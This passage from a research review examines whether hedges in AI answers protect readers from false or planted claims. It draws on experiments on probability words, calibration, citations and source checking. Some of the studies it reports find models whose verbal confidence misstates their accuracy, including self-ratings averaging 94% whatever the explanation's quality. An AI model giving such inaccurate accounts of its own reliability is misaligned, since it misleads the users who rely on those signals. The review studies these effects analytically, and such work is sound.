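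This reading can make a hedge either stronger or weaker. A shopper who hopes the Brindle award is genuine could read "may not be" as a tactful way of saying that it is fake, which would make the hedge more effective than its literal meaning suggests. The hedge is less effective if the reader takes it for legal boilerplate, as a few participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues did. A translation task records a single percentage, so it can't show which kind of reasoning produced it.

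Whether a speaker says "it is certain" or "I am certain" also affects credibility. Teigen and Juanchich (2024), in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, asked people to choose between two experts, one who made a plain prediction and one who added a claim of certainty. When the prediction was about an election, 70% thought the expert who said "it is certain" was more likely to be right. In a follow-up with new participants, the expert said "I am certain" instead, and the share fell to 42%. For a sea-level forecast, the same change lowered the share from about two-thirds to 42%. The researchers suggest that "I am certain" sounds like one person's opinion, while "it is certain" implies that the facts are settled.

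The pattern didn't hold in every case. When two people in a pub estimated a driving distance, about 58% of participants thought the speaker who gave a plain estimate seemed more confident, whichever form the other speaker used. Claims of certainty are also the opposite of hedges, so we would be guessing if we concluded that "it is uncertain" lowers belief more than "I am uncertain". Experiments on AI answers have compared first-person and impersonal hedges directly.

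Teigen and Juanchich also found that a plain statement often sounds at least as sure as one labelled certain, perhaps because saying "I am certain" suggests that somebody disagrees. An AI answer with no hedge is therefore a strong claim, even if its developers think of it as neutral.

### When the assistant means something else

Even careful readers misread a hedge if the assistant uses the word differently than they do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models, the newest of them GPT-5.5, to put a number on each of 11 probability words, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models put the words in the same order as people did and gave similar, slightly higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among models and 37% among people. People in those studies tended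 to put "possible" either near zero or near 50%, so the models seem to use only the second of these meanings.

A model may define a word as people do but use it differently. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected hedged answers from several models and checked which were right. They then gave each phrase a score between 0 and 1, choosing the scores that together best predicted whether an answer was correct. For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answering science questions, "very likely" scored 0.36, although people take the phrase to mean about 85%. "I think" scored 0.71, so it was a better sign of a correct answer.

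These scores show that the strength of GPT-4o's wording was a poor guide to its accuracy on these questions, but they don't measure how often it was right when it used a given word. "Likely" scored exactly zero, which may be because few answers used it. The researchers note that rarely used phrases give unstable values.

If a model used its hedges consistently, readers could still learn how much confidence each one signals. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a hedged sentence by asking it the same question several more times and counting the answers that contradicted the sentence. They defined a hedge's meaning for each model as the model's average confidence when using it.

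These meanings were fairly accurate on new questions of the same kind, missing the model's actual confidence by 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. On other kinds of question, the error was 12 to 29 points, with GPT-5's rising from 11 to 26. A user who had learned how confident GPT-5 was when it used "probably" in one subject would often misjudge its confidence in another.

This way of measuring confidence would also miss a planted claim. An assistant that finds the same false page on every attempt will give the same answer every time, and so be rated as confident. Even a model whose hedges perfectly matched this kind of confidence could then repeat the claim about the Brindle award with no hedge.

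Such a mismatch can cost users money. In an invented example, an assistant describes 100 claims as "likely", and 45 of them are true. One of the 100 is that the Brindle kettle won an award. A shopper would pay £20 extra for a kettle that had definitely won, and the shop charges £12 extra for this one. The shopper takes "likely" to mean 75%, the median in Kucharski's data, so they value the award at 0.75 × £20 = £15 and buy the kettle. At the true rate of 45%, the award is worth only 0.45 × £20 = £9, so shoppers who reason this way lose £3 on average.

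The shopper noticed the hedge, understood it as most people do and lowered the award's value from £20 to £15. Buying makes sense for anyone who takes "likely" to mean more than 60%, and about nine in ten people in Kucharski's data put it at 60% or higher. If the assistant had written "may", the median reader would have valued the award at £8 and decided not to buy.

### Misreading a hedge and ignoring it

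None of this research shows that readers ignore hedges. The question in a translation task is entirely about the hedge, so participants can't pass over it as someone skimming an AI answer might. Participants also report what they think the speaker means, which may differ from what they believe themselves.

When people look at a hedge, they notice the doubt. In two studies by Teigen and Juanchich, participants compared a speaker who said that two towns were 50 miles apart with one who gave the same distance for another pair of towns but was "not certain". The speaker who did not hedge seemed more confident to 94% of participants in the first study and 99% in the second.

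In the first study, 61% of participants took the unsure speaker to mean "around" 50 miles. Other participants learned that both speakers' estimates were wrong by ten miles and rated how correct each speaker had been on a seven-point scale. The unsure speaker averaged 5.3 and the speaker who didn't hedge averaged 2.3. Taking doubt to mean "roughly" is reasonable for driving distances, where an unsure estimate is usually close. But a reader who treats a planted figure such as Germain's 7.5 hot dogs the same way will assume that it is roughly right when it is made up. An assistant that hedges may also lose less of its users' trust when it is wrong.

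A rough calculation shows how much protection each word would give a reader who simply adopted the speaker's probability. In one of Teigen and Juanchich's studies, participants took an expert's plain prediction to mean a probability of 84% on average. The averages in Kucharski's data are 71% for "probable", 42% for "may happen" and 19% for "unlikely". If 20% of people would believe the claim without ever having seen it, as in the earlier kettle example, the protection share is:

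- "probable": (84 − 71) ÷ (84 − 20), or about 20%
- "may": (84 − 42) ÷ (84 − 20), or about 66%
- "unlikely": (84 − 19) ÷ (84 − 20), or slightly over 100%

The figures come from different people judging different sentences, so only the large differences between the words mean much. By these figures, "probably" would remove only about a fifth of the harm even if every reader understood it and acted on it. So if an experiment finds that "probably" barely lowers belief in a false claim, readers may have ignored the word or read it correctly. Researchers could distinguish the two by testing a hedge strong enough that readers who heeded it would clearly change their minds. They could also ask each reader what the word means and compare the answer with how strongly that reader believes the claim.

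## Experiments that added uncertainty to AI answers

Researchers have tested whether hedges change what people believe or do by showing them AI answers with and without a hedge and comparing the results. The false answers in these experiments were ordinary mistakes or examples the researchers wrote themselves, not misinformation planted online. The experiments still give the best available estimates of how much a hedge helps.

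### Medical questions and an unreliable assistant

The experiment by Kim and colleagues is the best suited to calculating a protection share, because it included all three groups that the formula needs. Each of the 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. The researchers chose questions that most lay people can't answer and that a search engine doesn't settle straight away, and they let participants look things up. They assigned people at random to four groups:

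- 104 people saw AI answers with no hedges.
- 92 people saw AI answers, half of which opened with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me".
- 94 people saw AI answers, half of which opened with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".
- 114 people saw no AI answers and didn't know that the study involved an AI.

The eight answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, with light edits, and four were wrong. For each participant in the hedged groups, the researchers randomly picked four answers to open with a hedge, so a hedge gave no clue to whether an answer was wrong. The rest of each answer was the same in every version.

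In the final questionnaire, 90% of the first-person group and 88% of the impersonal group said they had noticed the AI expressing uncertainty. Ordinary readers may notice hedges less often, because the researchers discarded 252 of 656 responses for signs of bots or careless answering.

The groups differed most on the four questions that the AI got wrong:

| Group | Right answers when the AI was wrong | Right answers when the AI was right |
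|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 33.0% | 88.5% |
| AI, impersonal hedges on half | 40.1% | 88.7% |
| AI, first-person hedges on half | 47.8% | 90.2% |
| No AI | 64.7% | 77.9% |

People who saw the AI's wrong answers without hedges gave a wrong answer themselves 67.0% of the time, compared with 35.3% of the time for people without the AI. The protection shares follow from the formula given earlier:

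- First-person hedges: (67.0 − 52.2) ÷ (67.0 − 35.3), or about 47%
- Impersonal hedges: (67.0 − 59.9) ÷ (67.0 − 35.3), or about 22%

These shares cover all the wrong answers that each group saw, and only half of those answers carried a hedge. Kim and colleagues also report results separately for hedged and unhedged answers. In the first-person group, people were right on 52.0% of the questions where the AI gave a hedged wrong answer and 43.6% of those where it gave an unhedged one. In the impersonal group, the figures were 48.0% and 32.8%. The protection share therefore depends on what one compares:

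| Comparison | First-person hedge | Impersonal hedge |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong answers in the hedged group against the no-hedge group | 47% | 22% |
| Hedged against unhedged wrong answers within the same group | 40% | 48% |
| Hedged wrong answers against the no-hedge group | 60% | 47% |

The last two rows matter more for a planted claim because they measure the effect on the hedged answer. They suggest that a hedge removed roughly half the harm. People still gave the AI's wrong answer about half the time after reading that the AI was unsure of it.

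The first-person hedge looks much better than the impersonal one in the top row because its effect spread to other answers. Even on wrong answers without a hedge, the first-person group did better than the no-hedge group (43.6% against 33.0%), while the impersonal group did not (32.8%). Participants' explanations fit this pattern. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the hedges to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group, where more people blamed conflicting information or a hard question. A reader who takes "I'm not sure" as a sign of a weak assistant has reason to doubt its other answers too. A source caveat concerns one page, so it would probably affect only the claim it accompanies, as the impersonal hedge did.

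All of these shares are rough estimates. In the planned comparison of accuracy across all eight questions, only the first-person group differed significantly from the no-hedge group (72.8% against 63.9%). The impersonal group's higher accuracy (67.9%) could be due to chance. The researchers added the split between right and wrong AI answers afterwards as an exploratory analysis. The standard errors for overall accuracy, which measure how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, were 7 to 9 percentage points. Only four of the AI answers were wrong, so one unusual question could also shift the results.

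The baseline matters just as much. Here, nearly everyone without the AI searched the web, and the baseline reflects that. If they had guessed instead, they would have gotten about 50% of the answers right, and the shares in the top row would rise to 87% and 42%.

### What a hedge costs when the answer is right

Hedges also led people to reject some correct answers. When the AI was right, an impersonal hedge lowered their accuracy by 11.7 points. A first-person hedge lowered it by 3.0 points according to the text of the paper by Kim and colleagues, or 3.7 according to the description of its chart, which gives a starting value of 92.9% instead of 92.2%.

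These results give measured values for the break-even calculation in the first section. A first-person hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. It therefore prevents more errors than it causes if the answer has more than a 26% chance of being wrong (3.0 ÷ 11.4), or 31% with the chart's value. An impersonal hedge raised accuracy by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong, but it lowered accuracy more than the first-person hedge did when the AI was right, so it breaks even at 43%.

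A developer can also have the assistant leave the claim out, and the group without the AI shows roughly what happens then. Its members did better than people who read a wrong answer with a first-person hedge (64.7% against 52.0%) but worse than people who read a right answer with that hedge (77.9% against 89.2%). Leaving the answer out therefore works better than a first-person hedge when the chance of error is above about 47%.

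By these estimates, the best choice is a bare answer when the chance of error is below about 26%, a first-person hedge between 26% and 47%, and no answer above that. The impersonal hedge is never the best choice, because it does better than a bare answer only above 43%, where giving no answer does better still. The standard errors are too large for the exact thresholds to be reliable, and the thresholds assume that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. But the reasoning applies to the Brindle kettle. If only the maker's blog reports the award, the claim may well be more likely false than true, and leaving it out is then better than a mild hedge.

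Developers may have another reason to avoid first-person hedges. On a five-point scale of willingness to use the system, the first-person group averaged 2.91, compared with 3.25 for the group that saw no hedges and 3.36 for the impersonal group. One participant called the AI "very non-committal". The hedges appeared on every second answer, though, and users would probably mind hedges less if an assistant hedged only dubious claims.

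### One screenshot and one rating

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect in a much larger experiment, with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person spent at least 30 seconds looking at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation about how to care for a snake plant, how to calculate the acceleration of a block, or what dose of a blood pressure drug to take. Half of the screenshots contained a wrong answer, such as advice to water the plant every day.

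Some screenshots had no reliability marker and some had only source icons. The rest signalled either high or low confidence in one of four ways: a short label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or source icons with a sentence about the evidence. That sentence is similar to the source caveats that a planted claim needs. The low-confidence version for the plant included the words "Not many sources list these same instructions" and advice to double-check.

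Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Answers with a low-confidence signal averaged 3.62 and answers with a high-confidence signal averaged 3.77. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is tiny, equivalent to 15 in every 100 readers lowering their rating by one point and the rest not changing theirs. If answers with no confidence signal would be rated somewhere between the two, the gap also overstates the effect of adding a hedge to them.

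The low-confidence signals lowered ratings of right and wrong answers by about the same amount, as expected, since the researchers assigned the signals regardless of accuracy. Right answers averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so being correct raised ratings no more than a high-confidence label did. These averages imply that a wrong answer with a low-confidence signal scored about 3.5, still on the accurate side of the scale. There was no sign that the sentence about sources worked better or worse than a plain label.

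An experiment like this isolates the effect of a few words, because nothing else differs between the groups. It can't show what people would do with the answer, because participants didn't have to act on it. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that people who don't have to decide anything have less reason to pay attention to a confidence signal. A protection share also can't be calculated, because no group rated the same claims without first seeing the chatbot's answer.

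The difference between ratings and behaviour explains only part of the gap between the two studies. Kim and colleagues also asked people to rate their confidence in each AI answer on a five-point scale. A first-person hedge lowered that rating by 0.44 points and an impersonal one by 0.30, two to three times the difference that Warren and colleagues found. Several features of the designs could account for this:

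- Participants in the medical experiment saw hedged and unhedged answers side by side, so the hedged ones stood out. Participants in the screenshot experiment saw one answer and had nothing to compare it with.
- Kim and colleagues put the hedge at the start of the answer, in place of "Yes" or "No". In the screenshots, the doubt mostly came after the answer or in a label underneath, when the reader had already taken in the claim.
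- People in the medical experiment had to commit to an answer and could search the web if they felt unsure.

Higher stakes are a less likely explanation. Neither study's participants were asking about their own health, and Warren and colleagues found that confidence signals had, if anything, weaker effects on the medical question than on the others.

After participants in the screenshot experiment had given their ratings, the researchers told them whether the chatbot's answer was correct and asked again how much they trusted the chatbot. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen a high-confidence signal and by 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one. Trust fell most after wrong answers with high-confidence signals. This supports the suggestion in the previous section that an assistant loses less trust over a mistake if it hedged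 beforehand. A hedge may therefore protect a company's reputation even when it does little to stop readers from believing the claim.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The hedges in both experiments were unrelated to how sure the AI was. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, examined what happens when hedges match the AI's confidence. They showed 301 people 40 questions each, with a language model's answers. Some questions were multiple-choice, from school and professional subjects, and others were trivia. Participants estimated the probability that the model was right.

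One group of participants read the models' ordinary explanations and overestimated the models' accuracy. Another group read explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Their estimates closely followed the wording, whichever model had produced the answer.

Steyvers and colleagues used two measures of how well people judged the answers. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident people are and how often the answers are right. If people are 90% confident in a set of answers and 60% of them are right, the error for that set is 30 points. Discrimination is the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

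| Model answering | Calibration error, ordinary wording | Calibration error, matched wording | Discrimination, ordinary wording | Discrimination, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 26.4 points | 15.0 points | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 29.1 points | 22.5 points | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 16.5 points | 11.1 points | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped with all three models, but no participant used an assistant that did this. Participants saw the three levels of wording on all kinds of answers, and the researchers then calculated the scores from only the ratings where the wording happened to suit the model's internal confidence. A summary by UC Irvine (2025), the researchers' university, describes the wording as linked to the model's confidence during the experiment, which is not quite accurate. The researchers also chose the cut-offs between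 "sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure" to give the best scores on the same data, which makes the result look better than it should. When they averaged over all possible cut-offs for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 20.3 points, still below the 26.4 for ordinary wording.

In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also picked an answer themselves. Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped them judge the model's answers, but it did not make their own choices more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. They could tell that an answer was unreliable, but didn't know enough to find a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

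In the medical experiment, by contrast, people could search the web, and hedges did improve their answers to the questions that the AI got wrong. Doubt seems to help most when readers can act on it. Someone who doubts that a kettle won a safety award can refuse to pay extra for the award without knowing who really won it, an option that a multiple-choice test doesn't offer.

Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If an assistant writes "I'm not sure the Brindle kettle won an award" and then spends three sentences on what the award is for, the extra detail may weaken the hedge. This is an extrapolation, because they didn't compare the same claim with and without irrelevant detail.

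### Reasons for and against an answer

Phrases like "I'm not sure" express doubt without explaining it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (May 2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested whether people judge AI answers better when given reasons. They gave high school graduates eight hard problems each in mathematics, physics or chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. An AI had answered half of the problems correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

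Five groups of 25 people saw the answers presented in different ways. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw an explanation that a second model had written to defend the answer, whether or not the answer was right. A third saw arguments for and against it. The other two saw the model's reasoning, one in full and one in summary.

| Material shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
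|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| Reasons for | 58.0% | 74.0% |
| Reasons for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% |
| Full reasoning | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 51.0% | 66.0% |

People were more willing to accept any answer when they saw only reasons supporting it. Adding reasons against it reduced the share of wrong answers they accepted by 11 percentage points and the share of right answers by 6. People who saw both sides still accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones than people who saw only the answer. In the medical experiment, by contrast, a plain hedge made people less likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong.

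This is likely because arguments contain information that "I'm not sure" doesn't. The case against an answer tends to be weak when the answer is true and can be strong when it is false, so a reader who follows the arguments can sometimes tell whether the answer is true. For the kettle, the case for would be that the maker's blog names the award and the year. The case against, which a source caveat gives in brief, would be that no awarding body lists it and only the maker mentions it.

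Each group in the study judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance alone would typically shift the difference between two groups by about 7 points. The 7-point advantage of showing both sides over showing only the answer could easily be luck. The 11-point advantage over showing one-sided reasons is more suggestive of a real effect.

The effect also depended on whether participants thought they knew how to solve the problem. When they did, they judged the answer correctly 80.0% of the time if shown only the answer, but 61.5% of the time if shown both sides. When they had no idea how to solve it, seeing both sides raised correct judgements from 46.7% to 56.7%. Most people who read a planted claim are in the second position, since they wouldn't have asked if they already knew the answer.

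### Why planted claims are a different case

Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random to measure the effect of the wording alone. In real use, it also matters which answers get a hedge, and *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) shows how much. In its task, a person describes puzzle pieces to an AI, which picks and places them out of the person's sight. The AI sometimes picks the wrong piece because the description fits several. The researchers showed 210 people recordings of such exchanges and asked whether they would accept the AI's move.

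When the AI sent its usual brief message, people accepted 78% of wrong moves and couldn't tell them from right ones. In another version, the AI described the piece it had chosen and added a hedge only when the choice was wrong. The researchers could arrange this because they knew the right answers. Acceptance of wrong moves fell to 36%, while people still accepted 74% of right ones. The detailed description caused some of this drop, so the effect of the hedge alone was smaller.

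Real assistants can't detect their own errors with certainty, so Poelitz and colleagues also tried adding hedges based on the model's own uncertainty, which was only slightly better than chance at identifying wrong moves. People deferred to these hedges without making better decisions, and the researchers concluded that such hedges can do more harm than good. Even with perfectly placed hedges, people accepted more than a third of the wrong moves, so better placement alone wouldn't make hedges fully protective.

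An assistant that is right 75% of the time and adds "I'm about 75% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the reader still can't tell which answers to doubt. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) draws this distinction between knowing an average error rate and knowing which answers are errors. It reports that models' confidence scores typically reach 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions, on the discrimination scale that Steyvers and colleagues used. In one of its examples, a model that withheld its least confident answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% would also withhold more than half of its correct answers.

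Models' wording is a less reliable guide than these scores, as the previous section showed. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes how Harsha and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence in their own explanations. The ratings averaged 94%, regardless of the explanation's quality.

Planted claims are harder to hedge because the error is in the source, not the model. A model that keeps finding the same false page will seem confident, so a hedge based on its confidence won't appear. More useful warning signs are that the seller owns the page, no independent site repeats the claim, or the site is only a week old. An assistant that hedged on those grounds could place its hedges much better than the random placement in the medical experiment. It could also do worse if the person who planted the claim set up several sites that agree with each other.

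Two other differences from everyday use affect how far the results apply. In the experiments by Kim, Warren and Palod and their colleagues, half of the AI's answers were wrong. People who use an assistant every day are used to mostly good answers and may take its hedges less seriously. But they also see whether those hedges were justified. Poelitz and colleagues cite research by Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that the accuracy people observe affects their acceptance of an AI's answers more than its stated confidence does. If an assistant's hedges are usually justified, its users could learn to heed them over time. Experiments that last 20 minutes and give people no feedback can't detect such learning.

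No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have added a hedge to a planted claim in an AI answer and then measured what readers believed. One of the nearest matches is *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a set of experiments with persuasive chatbots. Participants stated their belief on a topic, and some then read a general warning. All participants talked for at least three exchanges with a model that tried to change their minds. Afterward, they stated their belief again. The warning reduced the model's influence.

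That warning came before the conversation and didn't concern any particular claim, so it was more like a standing disclaimer than a hedge. In one experiment, a further group also learned the model's specific motives before talking to it. This is closer to a source caveat, since it tells people who wants them to believe something and why. But the model was doing the persuading itself, whereas an assistant that repeats a planted claim is usually passing on someone else's message without appearing to persuade the reader.

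A direct test would not need to be large. If the bare claim about the kettle left 60% of readers believing in the award and a hedged version left 45%, an experiment with about 170 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finding out which hedge works best is harder. Distinguishing a hedge that leaves 45% believing the claim from one that leaves 40% would take about 1,500 people per group if each person saw only one answer.

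## Whether a hedge makes people check the source

A hedge can protect readers directly by lowering their belief in a claim, or indirectly by prompting them to look for better evidence. A shopper who reads "I'm not sure, but I think the Brindle kettle won a national safety award" might open the linked page, notice that the kettle's maker wrote it, and ignore the award.

A hedge can protect people indirectly by getting them to check the source. This works only if they check more than they otherwise would, find a reason to disbelieve the claim, and act on that reason.

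### How often people check AI answers

Warren and colleagues, who ran the screenshot experiment, also surveyed 1,000 US adults who used an AI chatbot at least monthly. Of these, 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, 3.9% said they never did and 1.4% said they always did. The most common methods were searching online for more information and reviewing the AI's sources.

Browsing records show much less checking. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses records that 900 US adults agreed to share. They made 68,879 searches in a month, and Google showed an AI summary for 12,593 of them, according to TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*. Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic* quotes Pew's finding that people clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages with one. It also quotes Pew's finding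 that they clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% without one.

The gap between 8% and 15% doesn't prove that summaries halve clicking, because summaries appear more often for some kinds of search than for others. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran 11,372 real queries through Google in each of seven countries. An AI summary appeared for 49% of the questions but only 4% of the searches for a particular website, and people looking for a website nearly always click. The 1% figure doesn't depend on that comparison, and it is more relevant here because the links inside a summary are the sources it cites. But it doesn't count people who checked in another way, such as by running a second search.

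The survey and the browsing records can both be right, because the survey measures how many people ever check a source, while the records track individual visits. Ding, Facciani and colleagues measured both in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*. They had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate the answers, most of which came with numbered citations. Among participants who saw citations, 42% checked at least one, yet they checked only 9.8% of the answers. Even 9.8% is generous, because checking meant hovering the mouse over a citation to see the web address.

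A few people do most of the checking. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a follow-up by some of the researchers behind the medical experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard questions with answers from a fictional assistant. Four of the answers came with links. Of the participants, 189 never clicked a link, while 45 clicked one for all four answers. Those 45 people, 15% of the sample, accounted for 57% of the times anyone checked an answer.

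Self-reports also run high because people define checking loosely. The survey listed seven ways to verify an answer, including discussing the topic with a friend, so people who only did that occasionally may not have been counted as "never" checking. People also save their effort for what matters to them, and 39% of survey respondents said high stakes prompted them to double-check. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed said they would probably skip the sources when in a rush.

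### Whether marking doubt prompts a check

The best evidence that a hedge makes people check the source comes from a shopping task. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business. The better vehicle had more cargo space relative to its length. The first experiment included a comparison that the AI tool tended to get wrong. Only 47% of people using the tool chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using an ordinary search engine. Nobody who received a wrong answer went back to query a specific vehicle or measurement.

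In the second experiment, 120 people each used one of three versions of an AI search tool. The first highlighted numbers in red if the model had assigned them a probability of 50% or less and in green otherwise, the second showed only the red highlights, and the third showed plain text. On the hard comparison, 58% of the red-and-green group, 53% of the red-only group and 26% of the plain-text group chose correctly.

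Most of the gain came from follow-up questions. Among people with highlighting who had asked the tool to compare both vehicles at once, 5 of 24 followed up on an earlier task where the answer was right, and 15 of 31 followed up on the hard task. Without highlighting, only 2 of 19 followed up on either task. If we use the 93% from ordinary search as the no-exposure baseline, the protection share is (74 − 42) ÷ (74 − 7), or about 48%. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different models, but it is close to the estimates from the medical experiment.

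Follow-up questions were unusually useful in this study because the model was given the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the hard task. Anyone who asked again was likely to get the right numbers, but a shopper who asked again about the Brindle award would probably get an answer drawn from the same blog.

Li and Aral found a less encouraging response to highlighting. They had 4,927 US adults rate answers from Google's AI summaries to nine questions on topics such as gun control and vaccines. Orange highlighting meant that Google had found conflicting content or nothing relevant, and green meant similar content. People who saw highlighted answers trusted them 0.16 points less on a seven-point scale than people who saw plain ones. They also clicked less and spent five seconds less on each answer, so doubt seems to have made them move on rather than look further.

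Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether it shows high confidence (green) or low confidence (orange), but no group saw green alone. Trust was 0.34 points lower for answers with only orange than for answers with both colours. The average loss across the two versions was 0.16 points, so the orange-only answers probably account for nearly all of it. Green passages may therefore reassure readers enough to cancel out the orange ones, which is a risk if an assistant marks a planted claim as doubtful in an otherwise well-supported answer.

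The two experiments are compatible because their participants could respond to doubt in different ways. The car shoppers' task had a right answer, and they could look for it by typing another question. Li and Aral removed the links from the highlighted answers and asked only for ratings, so their participants had no source to open and no decision to get right. The highlighting in the car task also marked a real error, while Li and Aral found errors in only two of their nine answers, so their participants probably lost some trust that the answers deserved.

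The evidence that hedges lead people to open linked pages is weaker than the evidence that hedges lead them to ask follow-up questions. In the medical experiment, people clicked links about equally often whether or not they saw hedges. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park, did find a large effect. The researchers gave six people quiz questions in a laboratory, with a "View Source" button under each answer. Participants opened the source for 70% of the answers that contained "I'm not sure" and for 30% of those that didn't.

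The pilot also varied whether the citation was related to the answer. After opening a source, participants accepted 58% of answers with a matching citation and 16% of those with an unrelated one. These figures don't fit well with the overall acceptance rates. Together they imply that people who never opened the source accepted about 99% of answers with unrelated citations but only 62% of answers with matching ones, although they had no way to tell the two apart. The pilot had six participants, so it does little more than justify a larger study.

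### Leaving the doubtful part out

An assistant that suspects a claim is false could remove it instead of marking it. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) compared the two approaches in a study of 148 IBM employees. Participants each read four AI-written biographies of obscure people, in which about 43% of the individual facts were wrong. They then judged whether a statement about each person was correct, and could click a link to the person's Wikipedia page.

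| Version of the biography | Trust in the system (1 to 5) | Statements judged correctly | Opened the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marking | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| Reliable parts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| Doubtful parts removed | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| Doubtful parts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

People trusted the system more when it hid doubtful content than when it showed it. Those who had doubtful content hidden also judged statements better than those who saw it highlighted, but not significantly better than those who saw no marking. The group that saw highlighting opened the link least often, though the differences in link use could be due to chance. Some of them may have felt that the checking had already been done. Similarly, one person interviewed by Warren and colleagues took high-confidence labels to mean that the AI had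 already verified its answer.

These results show the most that hiding could achieve, because Do and Geyer used facts that people had already labelled true or false, so the system never hid a true statement. The edited biographies also left out the false statements that participants had to judge, which made those statements easier to reject. A real assistant would sometimes remove true claims, which readers can't recover as easily as hedged ones. The medical experiment suggested that leaving a claim out works better than a mild hedge only when the claim is about as likely to be false as true.

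Making a claim vaguer works when the details are wrong but the gist is right, as when one of Do and Geyer's examples changes "moving to Paris in 1950" to "moving to another country in the 1950s". But a planted claim is usually false at its core. "The Brindle kettle has received recognition for its safety" is vaguer than the original but still untrue, and harder to check because it no longer names an award.

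Removing the claim avoids this problem for a shopper who asked for a general review of kettles. That shopper will probably stay near the no-exposure baseline. Removal works less well for someone who asked whether the kettle had won an award. If the AI doesn't mention the award, that person may turn to a search engine, where they could find Kettle Notes with no warning attached.

### Links as a reason to believe

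Links that let people check an answer also make it look better supported. In Li and Aral's experiment, adding reference links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.12. Trust was just as high when one of the links was broken or irrelevant, even on the first question, when participants spent the most time. This was a fairly mild test, since the researchers replaced only one link per answer.

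Ding and colleagues showed some participants answers with random citations, all taken from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, although random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. People who checked a citation trusted the answer less, but the experiment can't show whether checking lowered their trust or whether people who already doubted the answer were more likely to check.

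The 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues seems to point the other way, because links made people less likely to accept wrong answers. It varied whether an answer came with links and whether it came with an explanation, meaning a paragraph of supporting detail:

| Material shown with the answer | Agreed with a wrong answer | Agreed with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| Links | 68.2% | 73.4% |
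| Explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Both | 76.9% | 79.9% |

The links in this experiment led to real, mostly accurate pages, so they tended to contradict the AI's wrong answers and support its right ones. Some participants wrote that they rejected an answer because the linked pages contradicted it. But when the AI was wrong, links still raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, so people who still answered wrongly after seeing links may have been more sure of their mistakes.

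When the AI was wrong and supplied links, most people who opened an accurate source still got the question wrong. Those who clicked a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Even if clicking caused the whole 12.8-point difference and a hedge doubled the share of people who click, from about a quarter to a half, correct answers would rise by only about 3 points (0.25 × 12.8). In the medical experiment, when the AI was wrong, opening its answer with a hedge raised users' accuracy by 8 to 15 points over an unhedged answer, without any clear change in clicking. By this estimate, a hedge protects people mostly by creating doubt and only a little by getting them to open links.

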